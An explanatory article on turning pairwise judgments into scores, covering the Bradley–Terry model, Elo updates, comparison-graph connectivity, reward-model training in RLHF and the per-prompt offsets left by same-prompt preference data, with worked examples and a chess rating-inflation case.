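# Turning sparse, noisy pairwise judgments into reward scores

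## How do comparisons between responses become a score?

Developers often evaluate a language model's responses by pairwise judgment, in which a person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. But a training algorithm needs a number for each response, and a leaderboard needs one for each model. Statisticians and psychologists have turned comparisons into numbers since the 1920s, and AI developers adopted their methods almost unchanged. The resulting number is a score, usually called a rating for a chess player or a language model and a reward for a response used in training.

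### Why compare instead of grading?

Graders use marks out of ten differently, so one person's 6 is another's 8. Otherwise, marks would be simpler than comparisons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer, even with no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once by giving marks from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared pairs (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they gave marks (0.697). Because the same experts judged the same paintings both times, neither the people nor the pictures can explain the difference. But the comparisons gave a ranking in arbitrary units, so the researchers needed the marks to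 tie it to the 1–5 scale.

AI judges give the same few grades over and over, so many responses tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt got identical grades. The judge could still often tell tied responses apart when asked to compare them. On 3,662 tied pairs where one response was better by the reference standard, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

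The evidence for comparing responses rather than scoring them separately is mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small and now old OpenAI models gave the two responses average grades that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when forced to choose, but on questions with almost no difference in grade they often picked a different winner on the next run. Which method is more reliable also depends on what is being judged. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), separate scores for one pair of traits needed about seven judge calls per candidate to reach a reliability that comparisons reached with 1.6, but for quality, separate scores were more reliable to begin with. Comparing is a sensible default, but a single comparison is weak evidence, so many need to be pooled statistically.

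### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that each response has a score $s$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, the margin. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Margins are measured in logits, meaning that the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Ernst Zermelo worked out this model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Louis Thurstone's rival model of 1927 assumes that an item's impression varies from one look to the next along a normal (bell) curve, so it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. *The many routes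 to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

Hamilton and colleagues collect many arguments for the logistic version, and the most useful one here is about odds. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 7 to 3, it is natural to multiply the odds and expect A to beat C at 28 to 3. The Bradley–Terry model is the only one in which odds always multiply along a chain like this. This also makes sparse data usable, because comparisons of A with B and B with C provide evidence about A and C even if the judge never saw those two together.

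Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix the zero point by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. A score of 2.2 on its own doesn't show that a response is good, because all the responses in the set may be bad.

To find the scores, one looks for the values that make the observed results as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

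$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. Setting the slope of $\ell$ to zero shows that, at the best-fitting scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition as the starting point for the standard algorithms.

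### Three responses, thirty comparisons

Take three responses to one prompt, with ten comparisons for each pair. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. A has 17 wins in all, B has 9 (2 against A and 7 against C) and C has 4. The scores must satisfy

$$10\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + 10\,\sigma(s_A - s_C) = 17$$

$$10\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + 10\,\sigma(s_B - s_C) = 9$$

and the equation for C then holds automatically, because the wins always add up to 30.

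No simple formula solves these equations, but a procedure of Zermelo's gets there by repetition. It works with strengths, $\gamma = e^{s}$, and replaces each strength by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Start with all three strengths at 1. The first round gives 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4, and the second gives 1.97, 0.78 and 0.32. The ratio of A's strength to B's has by then gone from 1 to 1.9 to 2.5. It settles at 3.96, whose natural logarithm is 1.38.

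| Pair | Observed wins | Margin in logits | Margin in Elo points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 1.38 | 239 | 79.8% |
| B over C | 7 of 10 | 0.84 | 146 | 69.8% |
| A over C | 9 of 10 | 2.22 | 385 | 90.2% |

The predictions miss the observed rates by a fraction of a percentage point because no set of scores can match all three results. Multiplying the observed odds along the chain gives 9.33 to 1 for A over C, but the direct comparisons gave 9 to 1. The fitted scores give 9.17 to 1, with slight adjustments to the other two margins.

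The only information about the results that the equations use is the win totals. Suppose instead that A had beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 8 times and A had beaten C 8 times. The totals would again be 17, 9 and 4, so the fitted scores would be the same, even though A now does better against B than against the weaker C.

The Elo column uses the chess scale, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. One logit is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. With the average set at 1000, A is rated 1208, B 969 and C 823. The chess federation FIDE still uses a conversion table based on the normal curve, which gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 91% for a 385-point gap, compared with 90.2% on the logistic curve. For most purposes, the choice of curve makes a similarly small difference.

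### One game at a time

Fitting all the data together takes a computer. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, wanted a method that a player could work out by hand, and the US Chess Federation adopted his in 1960. After each game,

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(y - p), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - K\,(y - p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if A won, ½ for a draw and 0 if A lost, and $p$ is the result that the two ratings predicted for A. The step size $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. The current rules of FIDE (2023) put it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

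If A and B are at their fitted ratings and $K$ is 20, a win over B raises A's rating by only about 4 points, because the ratings already predict an 80% chance of it, and a loss lowers it by about 16. Eight wins and two losses cancel out, with 32 points gained and 32 lost. On average, the rating stops moving when expected wins equal actual wins, which is the condition that the full fit satisfies.

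The slope of the log-likelihood for a single game, with respect to A's score, is exactly $y - p$, so each Elo update is a small step uphill on the function that the full fit maximises. Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that the update matches the slope exactly only for the logistic curve. Elo's original rule used Thurstone's normal curve, so it follows the slope only approximately. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that Elo updates learn Bradley–Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods.

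Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1000, with $K$ at 40, and each wins one game against the other, the first winner ends on 998 and the second on 1002. A large $K$ makes ratings jumpy, while a small one makes them slow to reach their proper level. Szczecinski analyzed six years of the FIFA men's football ranking and found that most national teams' ratings had not yet settled.

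When compute is plentiful, a full refit is the better choice. *CoArena* (2026) describes a design for a public arena where people vote between AI agents that operate computers. The arena refits its published rating to all the votes every 30 seconds, which also lets it drop withdrawn votes. It shows an Elo-style figure beside that rating so that voters can see the effect of their own vote immediately.

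### From a table of scores to a reward model

So far every item has had its own entry in a table of scores. That works for 50 language models or a few thousand chess players, but not for responses, because a language model keeps writing new ones that nobody has compared with anything. Even the responses in a training set have too few comparisons. In their overview of datasets, Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, at about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, or one comparison per response. Each response has either won or lost its only comparison, so fitting a separate score to each would push the scores toward plus or minus infinity.

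The way out is to compute the score instead of looking it up. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a number $r(x, y)$. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry formula as before. For a pair in which the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the preferred response 1.38 higher, the loss is 0.22. If it scores the other response higher by the same margin, the loss is 1.60. As in Elo's rule, the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome. Unlike in Elo's rule, a change to the network's weights also moves the scores of thousands of other responses. This sharing lets the network score text it has never seen, but it can also make those scores wrong. The zero point is again arbitrary,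 separately for each prompt, because the loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this loss to modern neural networks and drew the comparison with Elo ratings. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. To allow for human error, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, however large the difference in reward between the clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

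Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for the whole procedure. People compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself, the algorithm would chase any response that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

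$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{(distance from the starting model)}$$

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. As Zhao's monograph shows, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

The three earlier responses show why the size of a score matters here, not only the order. Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal trained model produces A 73% of the time, B 19% and C 8%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the shares become 93%, 6% and 1%. Doubling all the margins while keeping $\beta$ at 1 has the same effect, so a reward model that overestimates the margins makes training more aggressive than intended.

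Nobody can list every possible response, so algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate the solution by sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with the language model's probabilities relative to those of the starting model.

### What the score belongs to

The same formula can score very different kinds of items, and their scores are easy to confuse. On a leaderboard, each scored item is a language model. The Chatbot Arena dataset has about 136,000 comparisons for 53 models, so each model appears in about 5,000 on average, across many kinds of prompts. A model's rating summarizes how often people prefer its answers to other models' answers, but doesn't measure the quality of any particular answer.

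A reward model scores an individual response. It usually bases the score on comparisons between other responses to other prompts, so the score is a prediction rather than a record of results.

A score can also place a response within a small group of samples. A developer may draw eight responses to one prompt to keep the best, or to reward the better ones in training. Only the order and margins within the group matter here, and a judge can compare the responses directly, as in the example of A, B and C. Coarse grades are nearly useless for this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, responses tied for the top grade in 99% of cases. The top response may still not be good if the other seven are poor.

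Research on ratings, much of it about chess and other sports, has studied four threats to scores of all these kinds:

- Poor connectivity: where no chain of comparisons joins two groups of items, nothing fixes the scores of one group relative to the other.
- Drift: the meaning of a rating can change over time, and in Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*, the chess statistics show that gaps below 2000 had come to overstate real differences in strength.
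- Intransitivity: if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores can reproduce the results.
- Uncertainty: by the formula in *CoArena*, 100 comparisons between two items still leave a 95% margin of error of at least 68 Elo points either way.

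## Which comparisons are needed before the scores mean anything?

The judge in the earlier example compared every pair of A, B and C ten times. Larger sets are rarely covered that fully, because fifty models form 1,225 pairs and a thousand responses form 499,500. Most pairs have no direct comparison, so the fit has to estimate their margins from comparisons involving other items. That works only if the comparisons link the items in the right way.

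In a comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that the judge has compared. Fang and colleagues note that all the items can be ranked together only if this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. But a connected graph isn't enough, because it also matters which item won each comparison.

### The Zermelo–Ford condition

Zermelo also found the exact requirement, which the American mathematician Lester Ford rediscovered in 1957. However the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Maximum likelihood then gives finite scores that are unique apart from the arbitrary zero point. If any split fails this test, no finite and unique scores exist.

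Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from loser to winner. The condition holds if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. A computer can check this quickly even for very large sets, without trying all the splits. A tie that counts as half a win for each side gives an arrow in both directions.

A, B and C pass the test, since even C has four wins. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, the three would have failed, even with ten comparisons for every pair.

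Comparisons can fail to determine the scores in two ways. The first is when two groups of responses are never compared with each other. Suppose the judge also compares three more responses, D, E and F, with each other but never with A, B or C. Adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F changes no predicted probability, so every offset between the two groups fits equally well. The margins within each group are still valid, but the data can't show whether D is better than A. The software may give no warning. Zermelo's procedure, run on all six responses, still settles on a definite strength for each, but doubling the starting strengths of D, E and F from 1 to 2 also doubles their final strengths.

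In the second kind of failure, the groups are compared with each other, but one side wins every time. Suppose a new response, G, beats C five times out of five. The probability of that result is 0.78 if G's margin over C is 3 logits, 0.97 if it is 5, and 0.9998 if it is 10. The probability keeps rising with the margin, so the best-fitting score for G is infinite. This can easily happen by luck, since an item that really wins 90% of the time has a 35% chance of winning its first ten comparisons. It can also happen to a whole group, in which case all its members' scores go to infinity together while the margins among them stay finite.

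The US Chess Federation (USCF) ran into both problems. In the late 1990s, its Ratings Committee reported that the system had trouble rating newcomers who had won or lost every game, and newcomers who had played only other unrated players. For games between two unrated players, the committee's revised system started from ratings based on the players' ages, which supplied information that the results could not.

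### What a penalty hides

A more common remedy is to subtract a penalty for extreme scores from the log-likelihood, and maximise

$$\ell(s) - \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{2\tau^2}$$

In Bayesian terms, this is a prior: an assumption, made before seeing any results, that scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$.

With the penalty from a normal prior, any set of comparisons gives exactly one best set of scores. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* for a wide family of models, including ones where the judge also indicates how much better the winner is. Each model is defined by how a judge's answers would vary between two equally good items. With the prior, a better result for an item always raises its score, and one new comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount.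 That limit reduces the damage from a misclick on Tournesol, a website that uses such a model to score videos from its users' comparisons. Without the prior, an item's score still never falls when its results improve, provided that scores can be plus or minus infinity.

These are good properties, but they don't make up for missing comparisons. The penalty makes the scores average exactly zero within each of the two groups that were never compared with each other, so the fit rates the groups as equally good on average. It would do so even if a strong model had written A, B and C and a weak one had written D, E and F. The usual error calculation makes matters worse by attaching a standard error to this difference of 0 between the group averages. With $\tau$ at 1, the standard error is 0.82 logits, but it comes entirely from the penalty, as does the difference itself.

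For the unbeaten response G, the data show only that its score should be high, and $\tau$ determines how high. If C's score is held at zero, the same five wins give G a score of 1.2 logits when $\tau$ is 1, 2.7 when $\tau$ is 3, and 4.7 when $\tau$ is 10.

The penalty acts like an imaginary item with a score of zero that has been compared with every real item. With $\tau$ at 1, it adds about as much information as four such comparisons per item, and with $\tau$ at 2, about as much as one. This is harmless when each item has hundreds of real comparisons. It is also reasonable when the items come from the same source, such as eight samples from one model, because the assumption of a common average is then probably close to true. It is risky when groups of items come from different sources and few comparisons connect them. A simple check is to test the Zermelo–Ford condition before fitting,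 then fit again with a larger $\tau$. If a margin changes a lot, it depends more on the penalty than on the judge's comparisons.

### Connected, but how well?

Data can pass the test and still give poor scores, because one thin link is enough to connect two large groups. The standard tool for measuring this is the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L$. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that an item took part in, and each entry off the diagonal is minus the number of comparisons between two items. For A, B and C it is

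$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & -10 & -10 \\ -10 & 20 & -10 \\ -10 & -10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that the scores change by amounts $v_1, v_2, \dots$ The matrix gives

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

which measures how strongly the comparisons resist that change. Raising every score by the same amount meets no resistance, so the smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero. The second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the resistance to the easiest change that alters at least one margin, among changes of a standard size. If the graph is in separate pieces, $\lambda_2$ is zero, because one piece can move freely against the rest. If a single comparison holds two big groups together, $\lambda_2$ is small. For A, B and C it is 30.

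Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turned this into bounds on the error. For maximum likelihood with $n$ items, the expected sum of squared errors across all the scores is at most a constant times $n/\lambda_2$. With $m$ comparisons, no method on any graph can guarantee an expected sum below a constant times $n^2/m$. The constants depend on how far apart the true scores can be, and without a limit on that range the worst-case error is infinite. The bounds also assume that the pairs are fixed in advance; a later section covers choosing pairs as results come in.

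Several shapes reach the best possible rate of $n^2/m$:

- the complete graph, which includes every pair;
- the star, where every item meets one central item and no other;
- the complete bipartite graph, where every item in one group meets every item in the other;
- the expander, where each item meets only a few others, but no large group hangs on by a few links.

For these shapes, the average error per item stays about the same as the set grows, as long as the number of comparisons per item doesn't change. Shah and colleagues favour an expander with few links per item when data are scarce, because a complete graph for $n$ items needs at least $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons to cover each pair once.

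Chains, rings and "barbells" (two densely connected halves joined by one link) do much worse. Their total error lies between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$, so even in the better case the number of comparisons per item must grow in proportion to the number of items. The bounds for a square grid were too loose to show whether that shape is optimal.

Counting the comparisons per item would not reveal any of this. Most items can have similar numbers of comparisons in a chain and in a star, and every item can have many comparisons even when the graph is disconnected.

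Testing the scores on new comparisons can also miss errors in the margins between items that the judge hasn't compared. Shah and colleagues measured the error in the margins, weighting each pair by how often the judge compared it. With $n$ items and $m$ comparisons, this error is of order $n/m$ for every connected graph. Scores from a chain therefore predict further comparisons between neighbours about as well as scores from a complete graph predict comparisons between its pairs. A developer who sets aside some comparisons to test the scores will see nothing wrong as long as those comparisons cover the same pairs as the rest.

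### Eight responses, seventy comparisons

Suppose there are eight responses of nearly equal quality and a budget of about 70 comparisons. A comparison whose winner has probability $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$ about the margin, which is 1/4 when the two items are equal. The information in the whole data set is then also a Laplacian, with each comparison weighted by its $p(1-p)$, a fact that Han, Tang and Xu (2024) use in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*.

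The same matrix describes an electrical network in which each comparison is a resistor. Its resistance is 1 divided by the comparison's information, which is 4 ohms when the two items have equal scores. With enough data, the variance of the estimated margin between two items is close to the network's resistance between them. Most cases need only two rules. Resistances along a chain add up, and ten identical resistors side by side have a tenth of the resistance of one.

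In a chain of eight items with ten comparisons per link, each of the seven links has a resistance of 0.4. The resistance between the two ends is therefore 2.8, and the standard error of their score difference is the square root of that, or 1.67 logits. In a star with ten comparisons per arm, two outer items are two arms apart, so the resistance is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.89. A complete graph spreads the same 70 comparisons over 28 pairs, an average of 2.5 per pair, and its many parallel routes reduce the standard error to 0.63.

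| Design | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Margin between | Standard error in logits | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 20 | any two items | 0.63 | 110 |
| Star | 10 | two outer items | 0.89 | 155 |
| Chain | 1.5 | the two ends | 1.67 | 291 |
| Two groups of four, one comparison between them | 0.47 | items in different groups | about 2.2 | about 376 |

In the last design, the single comparison between the groups contributes 4 ohms, and the routes to it on either side add 0.7. A 95% interval around a margin of zero would run from odds of about 70 to 1 in favour to 70 to 1 against, which is close to knowing nothing. Within each group, the standard error is 0.59, slightly lower than in the complete graph, so anyone who looked at only one group would think the data were excellent.

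Even 2.2 is too optimistic. Unless the single comparison between the groups is a tie, one group has never beaten the other, so the Zermelo–Ford condition fails and maximum likelihood puts the groups infinitely far apart. If the items compared across the gap are equal, the same group wins every comparison half the time when there are two, and about once in 500 times when there are ten.

Moving nine comparisons from inside the groups to the link between them, for a total of ten linking comparisons, reduces the error across the gap to 1.10 logits and raises the error within groups only from 0.59 to 0.63. Spreading those ten over four different pairs, instead of repeating one, reduces the error across the gap to about 0.8.

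The items were nearly equal in all these cases, which favors the star design most. Suppose the central item is a weak baseline that every other response beats 95% of the time. Each comparison then carries information of 0.0475 instead of 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two outer items' scores rises from 0.89 to 2.05 logits. Each outer item also has a 60% chance of winning all ten of its comparisons, which would give it an infinite score. A central item should therefore be about as good as the items around it.

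Han and colleagues prove a simpler rule for large sets. If the pairs are chosen at random and each item has enough comparisons, the error in each score approaches a normal distribution. Its variance is 1 divided by the total information in that item's own comparisons, regardless of the rest of the graph. Leaderboards can use results like this to build confidence intervals, as a later section discusses. But the rule depends on the pairs being chosen at random. An end item in the chain and an outer item in the star each have ten comparisons, so the rule gives a standard error of 0.89 for the margin in both cases. This is correct for the star but only about half the true standard error for the chain.

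### How many random pairs?

If someone draws pairs at random, the last items to join the graph are the ones not yet picked. After $m$ random comparisons among $n$ items, the expected number of items with no comparisons is about $n e^{-2m/n}$. This falls to one when $m$ reaches half of $n \log n$, where log is the natural logarithm, and to $1/n$ when $m$ reaches $n \log n$. Mathematicians have proved that in large random graphs these uncompared items are essentially the only obstacle to connecting the graph, so roughly $n \log n$ comparisons connect $n$ items.

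For a thousand responses, that is about 6,900 comparisons, or 14 per response. A carefully planned design could connect them with 999, but a design that sparse can have the problems seen in the chain and the star. The random design also tends to be well connected, because comparisons between any two large groups occur in proportion to the groups' sizes.

Finite scores can require more comparisons than that, because however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Han and colleagues guarantee finite scores under a condition that requires the number of comparisons per item to grow faster than $\log n / |\log c|$, where $n$ is the number of items and $c$ is the chance that the best item beats the worst. For the same $n$, this quantity is about 14 times larger when $c$ is 95% than when it is 50%, so a set with some very weak items needs many more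 comparisons than a set of closely matched ones.

Preference data used for training can fall far short of these requirements. In the HH-RLHF data, each response appears in one comparison, so the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. The next section covers what a reward model can learn from such data.

Fang and colleagues point out that much of the theory assumes pairs are chosen at random, while real comparison networks have clusters and a few items with far more links than the rest. For example, chess players mostly meet opponents from their own club or region, and one group in Virginia played almost no one outside it.

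### The prisoner with a 2712 rating

Claude Bloodgood was serving a life sentence for murder when he organised rated chess tournaments in a Virginia prison. Grinberg, in *Killer Bloodgood*, gives his ratings from the federation's annual lists as 1873 in 1978, 2234 in 1994, 2573 in 1995 and 2712 in 1996. The 1996 rating made him eligible for the national championship, and Borger (1999), in *Endgame*, reports that the federation ranked him second in the country. Virginia players who had faced him told Grinberg that he played more like a player rated 1700.

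If these players were right, the rating was about 1,000 points too high. On the Elo scale, a player rated 2712 is favored by about 340 to 1 over one rated 1700, but these players thought the match would be roughly even.

The prison tournaments can explain only part of the rise. Bloodgood was already at 2386 on the 1993 list, although Grinberg found no federation record of any games between 1977 and 1993, so that first jump of about 500 points is still unexplained. The climb from 2234 to 2712 fits the records better. Over five years from early 1994, he played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments, almost two games a day. With $K$ at 20, a win over someone 400 points lower earns 1.8 points, so about 260 such wins would add the 478 points.

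But winning alone can't raise a closed group's average rating when both players have the same $K$, because one player gains the points the other loses. The extra points have to come from outside, most obviously from newcomers whose first ratings are too high by the standards of the wider chess world. A strong regular player can then win those points. Grinberg thinks Bloodgood, a former rating statistician for the state federation, probably did this on purpose. Bloodgood denied doing anything wrong and blamed the way the federation ran its system. His intent matters much less to the statistics than to a judgment of him, since a closed group can drift away from the common scale without anyone cheating.

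Bloodgood's rating may have been a fair summary of his results against other inmates, but it had no reliable link to everyone else's. Some of the tournaments admitted outside players, but the link was still weak, like the single comparison between the two groups of four. A full fit with proper error estimates would have shown that it was very uncertain how the prison's players compared with the rest of the country. The published list gave his rating as a single number, like everyone else's. Three years later, Borger took it at face value, writing that a rating of 2639 made Bloodgood a grandmaster.

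The federation had noticed other ways that players could gain rating points without their opponents losing any. According to USCF's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996), some players were arranging private tournaments with opponents who were at their rating floor, the level below which a player's rating can't fall. The board banned such gains in matches and round-robin tournaments in February 1996, but the federation's delegates lifted the ban in August.

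The delegates barred prison members' ratings from "Top 50" lists and from use in invitations (Lieberman, 1996, *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*). The meeting's agenda also contained a subtler proposal from the Ratings Committee (USCF, 1996). When a prison member became a regular member, the federation would treat the old rating as provisional and as if it rested on one game. A few games against outsiders would then count for more than thousands inside the prison. That weighting is right for a national list, because only games against outsiders show how the prison's ratings compare with those elsewhere.

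## What does a reward model learn when responses are never compared across prompts?

The isolated pairs in HH-RLHF are typical of reward-model training data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which judges compare two responses to the same prompt.

These data fail the Zermelo–Ford condition in both possible ways. No chain of comparisons links one pair to another, and within each pair one response has won every time. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the first problem. Even if judges compared every pair among a hundred responses to each prompt, the graph would still have at least one separate piece per prompt.

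*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward datasets with a chatbot leaderboard where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. A reward dataset with $N$ responses typically has $N/2$ comparisons, far fewer than the roughly $N \log N$ needed to fit a separate score for each response. HH-RLHF has 160,000 comparisons, while $N \log N$ for its 320,000 responses is about 4 million.

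### Shared features do the connecting

A reward model can still learn from isolated pairs because it computes scores from features of the text, and the same features occur with many prompts. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the prompt and the response, and $w$ is a list of weights. The margin between two responses is then $w$ times the difference between their embeddings. Statisticians proposed this form of the Bradley–Terry model in 1973. Sports analysts use the same idea to rate a new team from its line-up or funding before it has played. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that this regression describes reward modelling better than the original model with its table of scores.

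Suppose that judges care only about factual errors, and that a response with one fewer error wins 73% of the time. The weight on errors is then −1 logit per error. Comparisons between two answers about vaccines help to estimate that weight, and so do comparisons between two answers about bread. The model has a few thousand weights to estimate instead of 320,000 separate scores, so 160,000 comparisons may be plenty. This assumes that an error matters equally in both subjects. A more flexible model can drop that assumption, but then fewer comparisons help to estimate the weight for each subject.

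Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained in this way learns the true margins given enough comparisons, assuming that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding and that few comparisons are very one-sided. But when embeddings are long, the error bound shrinks extremely slowly as comparisons are added. For Gemma 2B embeddings, which have 2,048 numbers, 40,000 comparisons reduce the main factor in the bound by only about 2%, even under fairly generous assumptions about smoothness. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method works with tens of thousands of comparisons. It probably does because good embeddings already make the reward a simple function of the embedding.

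The theorem also measures error on pairs like those in the training data. If each training pair contains two responses to the same prompt, the theorem covers only margins between such responses.

### The per-prompt offset

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone, and add it to the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

The margin between the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$ becomes

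$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) - r(x, y_l) - c(x) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The training loss depends only on this margin, so it stays the same. A reward model trained on same-prompt pairs therefore has a separate arbitrary offset $c(x)$ for every prompt, whereas a connected table of scores has a single arbitrary constant.

In the example about factual errors, suppose the embedding also has a feature that equals 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. Two responses to the same prompt never differ in this feature, so any weight on it fits the comparisons equally well. If the weight is 0, a vaccine answer with one error scores −1, which is higher than the −2 for a bread answer with two errors. If the weight is −3, the vaccine answer scores −4, which is lower than the bread answer's score.

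A trained network still gives every response a definite reward. The offsets $c(x)$ come from the random starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and side effects of learning the margins. These side effects can produce sensible offsets. For example, a network that has learned to mark down errors will give low rewards to all the responses to a prompt if they all contain errors. But the training data has no comparisons that test whether the scale is right across prompts. Further same-prompt pairs can't test this either, because the model's accuracy on them is the same for every choice of $c(x)$.

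### Where the offset matters

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a maths problem 2.5 and 1.1, and two poems written for another prompt 0.3 and −1.9. Adding 3 to both poems' rewards leaves the loss on each pair unchanged, but it affects some uses of the rewards:

| Use of the rewards | Effect of adding 3 to both poems |
|---|---|
| Pick the best response to each prompt | None |
| Score each response against its group's average | None |
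| Find the ideal model under KL-regularised training | None |
| Keep every response that scores above 1 | Four responses pass instead of two |
| Find the prompt with the lowest average reward | The maths problem replaces the poem |
| Average all four rewards | The average rises from 0.5 to 2.0 |

Best-of-n selection samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it never compares responses across prompts. Group-normalised reinforcement learning also samples several responses per prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the offset shared by all responses to the prompt, and this offset doesn't affect the standard deviation.

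For training with a KL penalty, the ideal model from the first section is, in symbols,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels. DPO relies on this too. Solving the equation for the reward gives

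$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss.

The offsets cancel in the ideal solution, but not at every training step. In PPO, they make the updates noisier until the algorithm has learned what reward to expect for each prompt. Subtracting the average reward across a batch of different prompts doesn't remove the offsets.

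Applying a threshold to rewards is riskier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward isn't the probability that a response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need a further step to convert rewards into probabilities. That step helps, but it usually applies one curve to all prompts, so two responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities even if one reward is due to its prompt's offset. The filter can therefore be right on average but too strict for medical questions and too lax for legal ones. Setting the threshold on the margin over a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset, although a response can beat a poor reference without being good enough to use.

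Comparing two language models by their average reward is safe if both answer the same prompts, because the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The offsets don't cancel when the prompts differ, for example when a company tracks the average reward on its users' questions from month to month. A rise could mean that the responses improved or that users asked about other things.

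### Is the right order enough?

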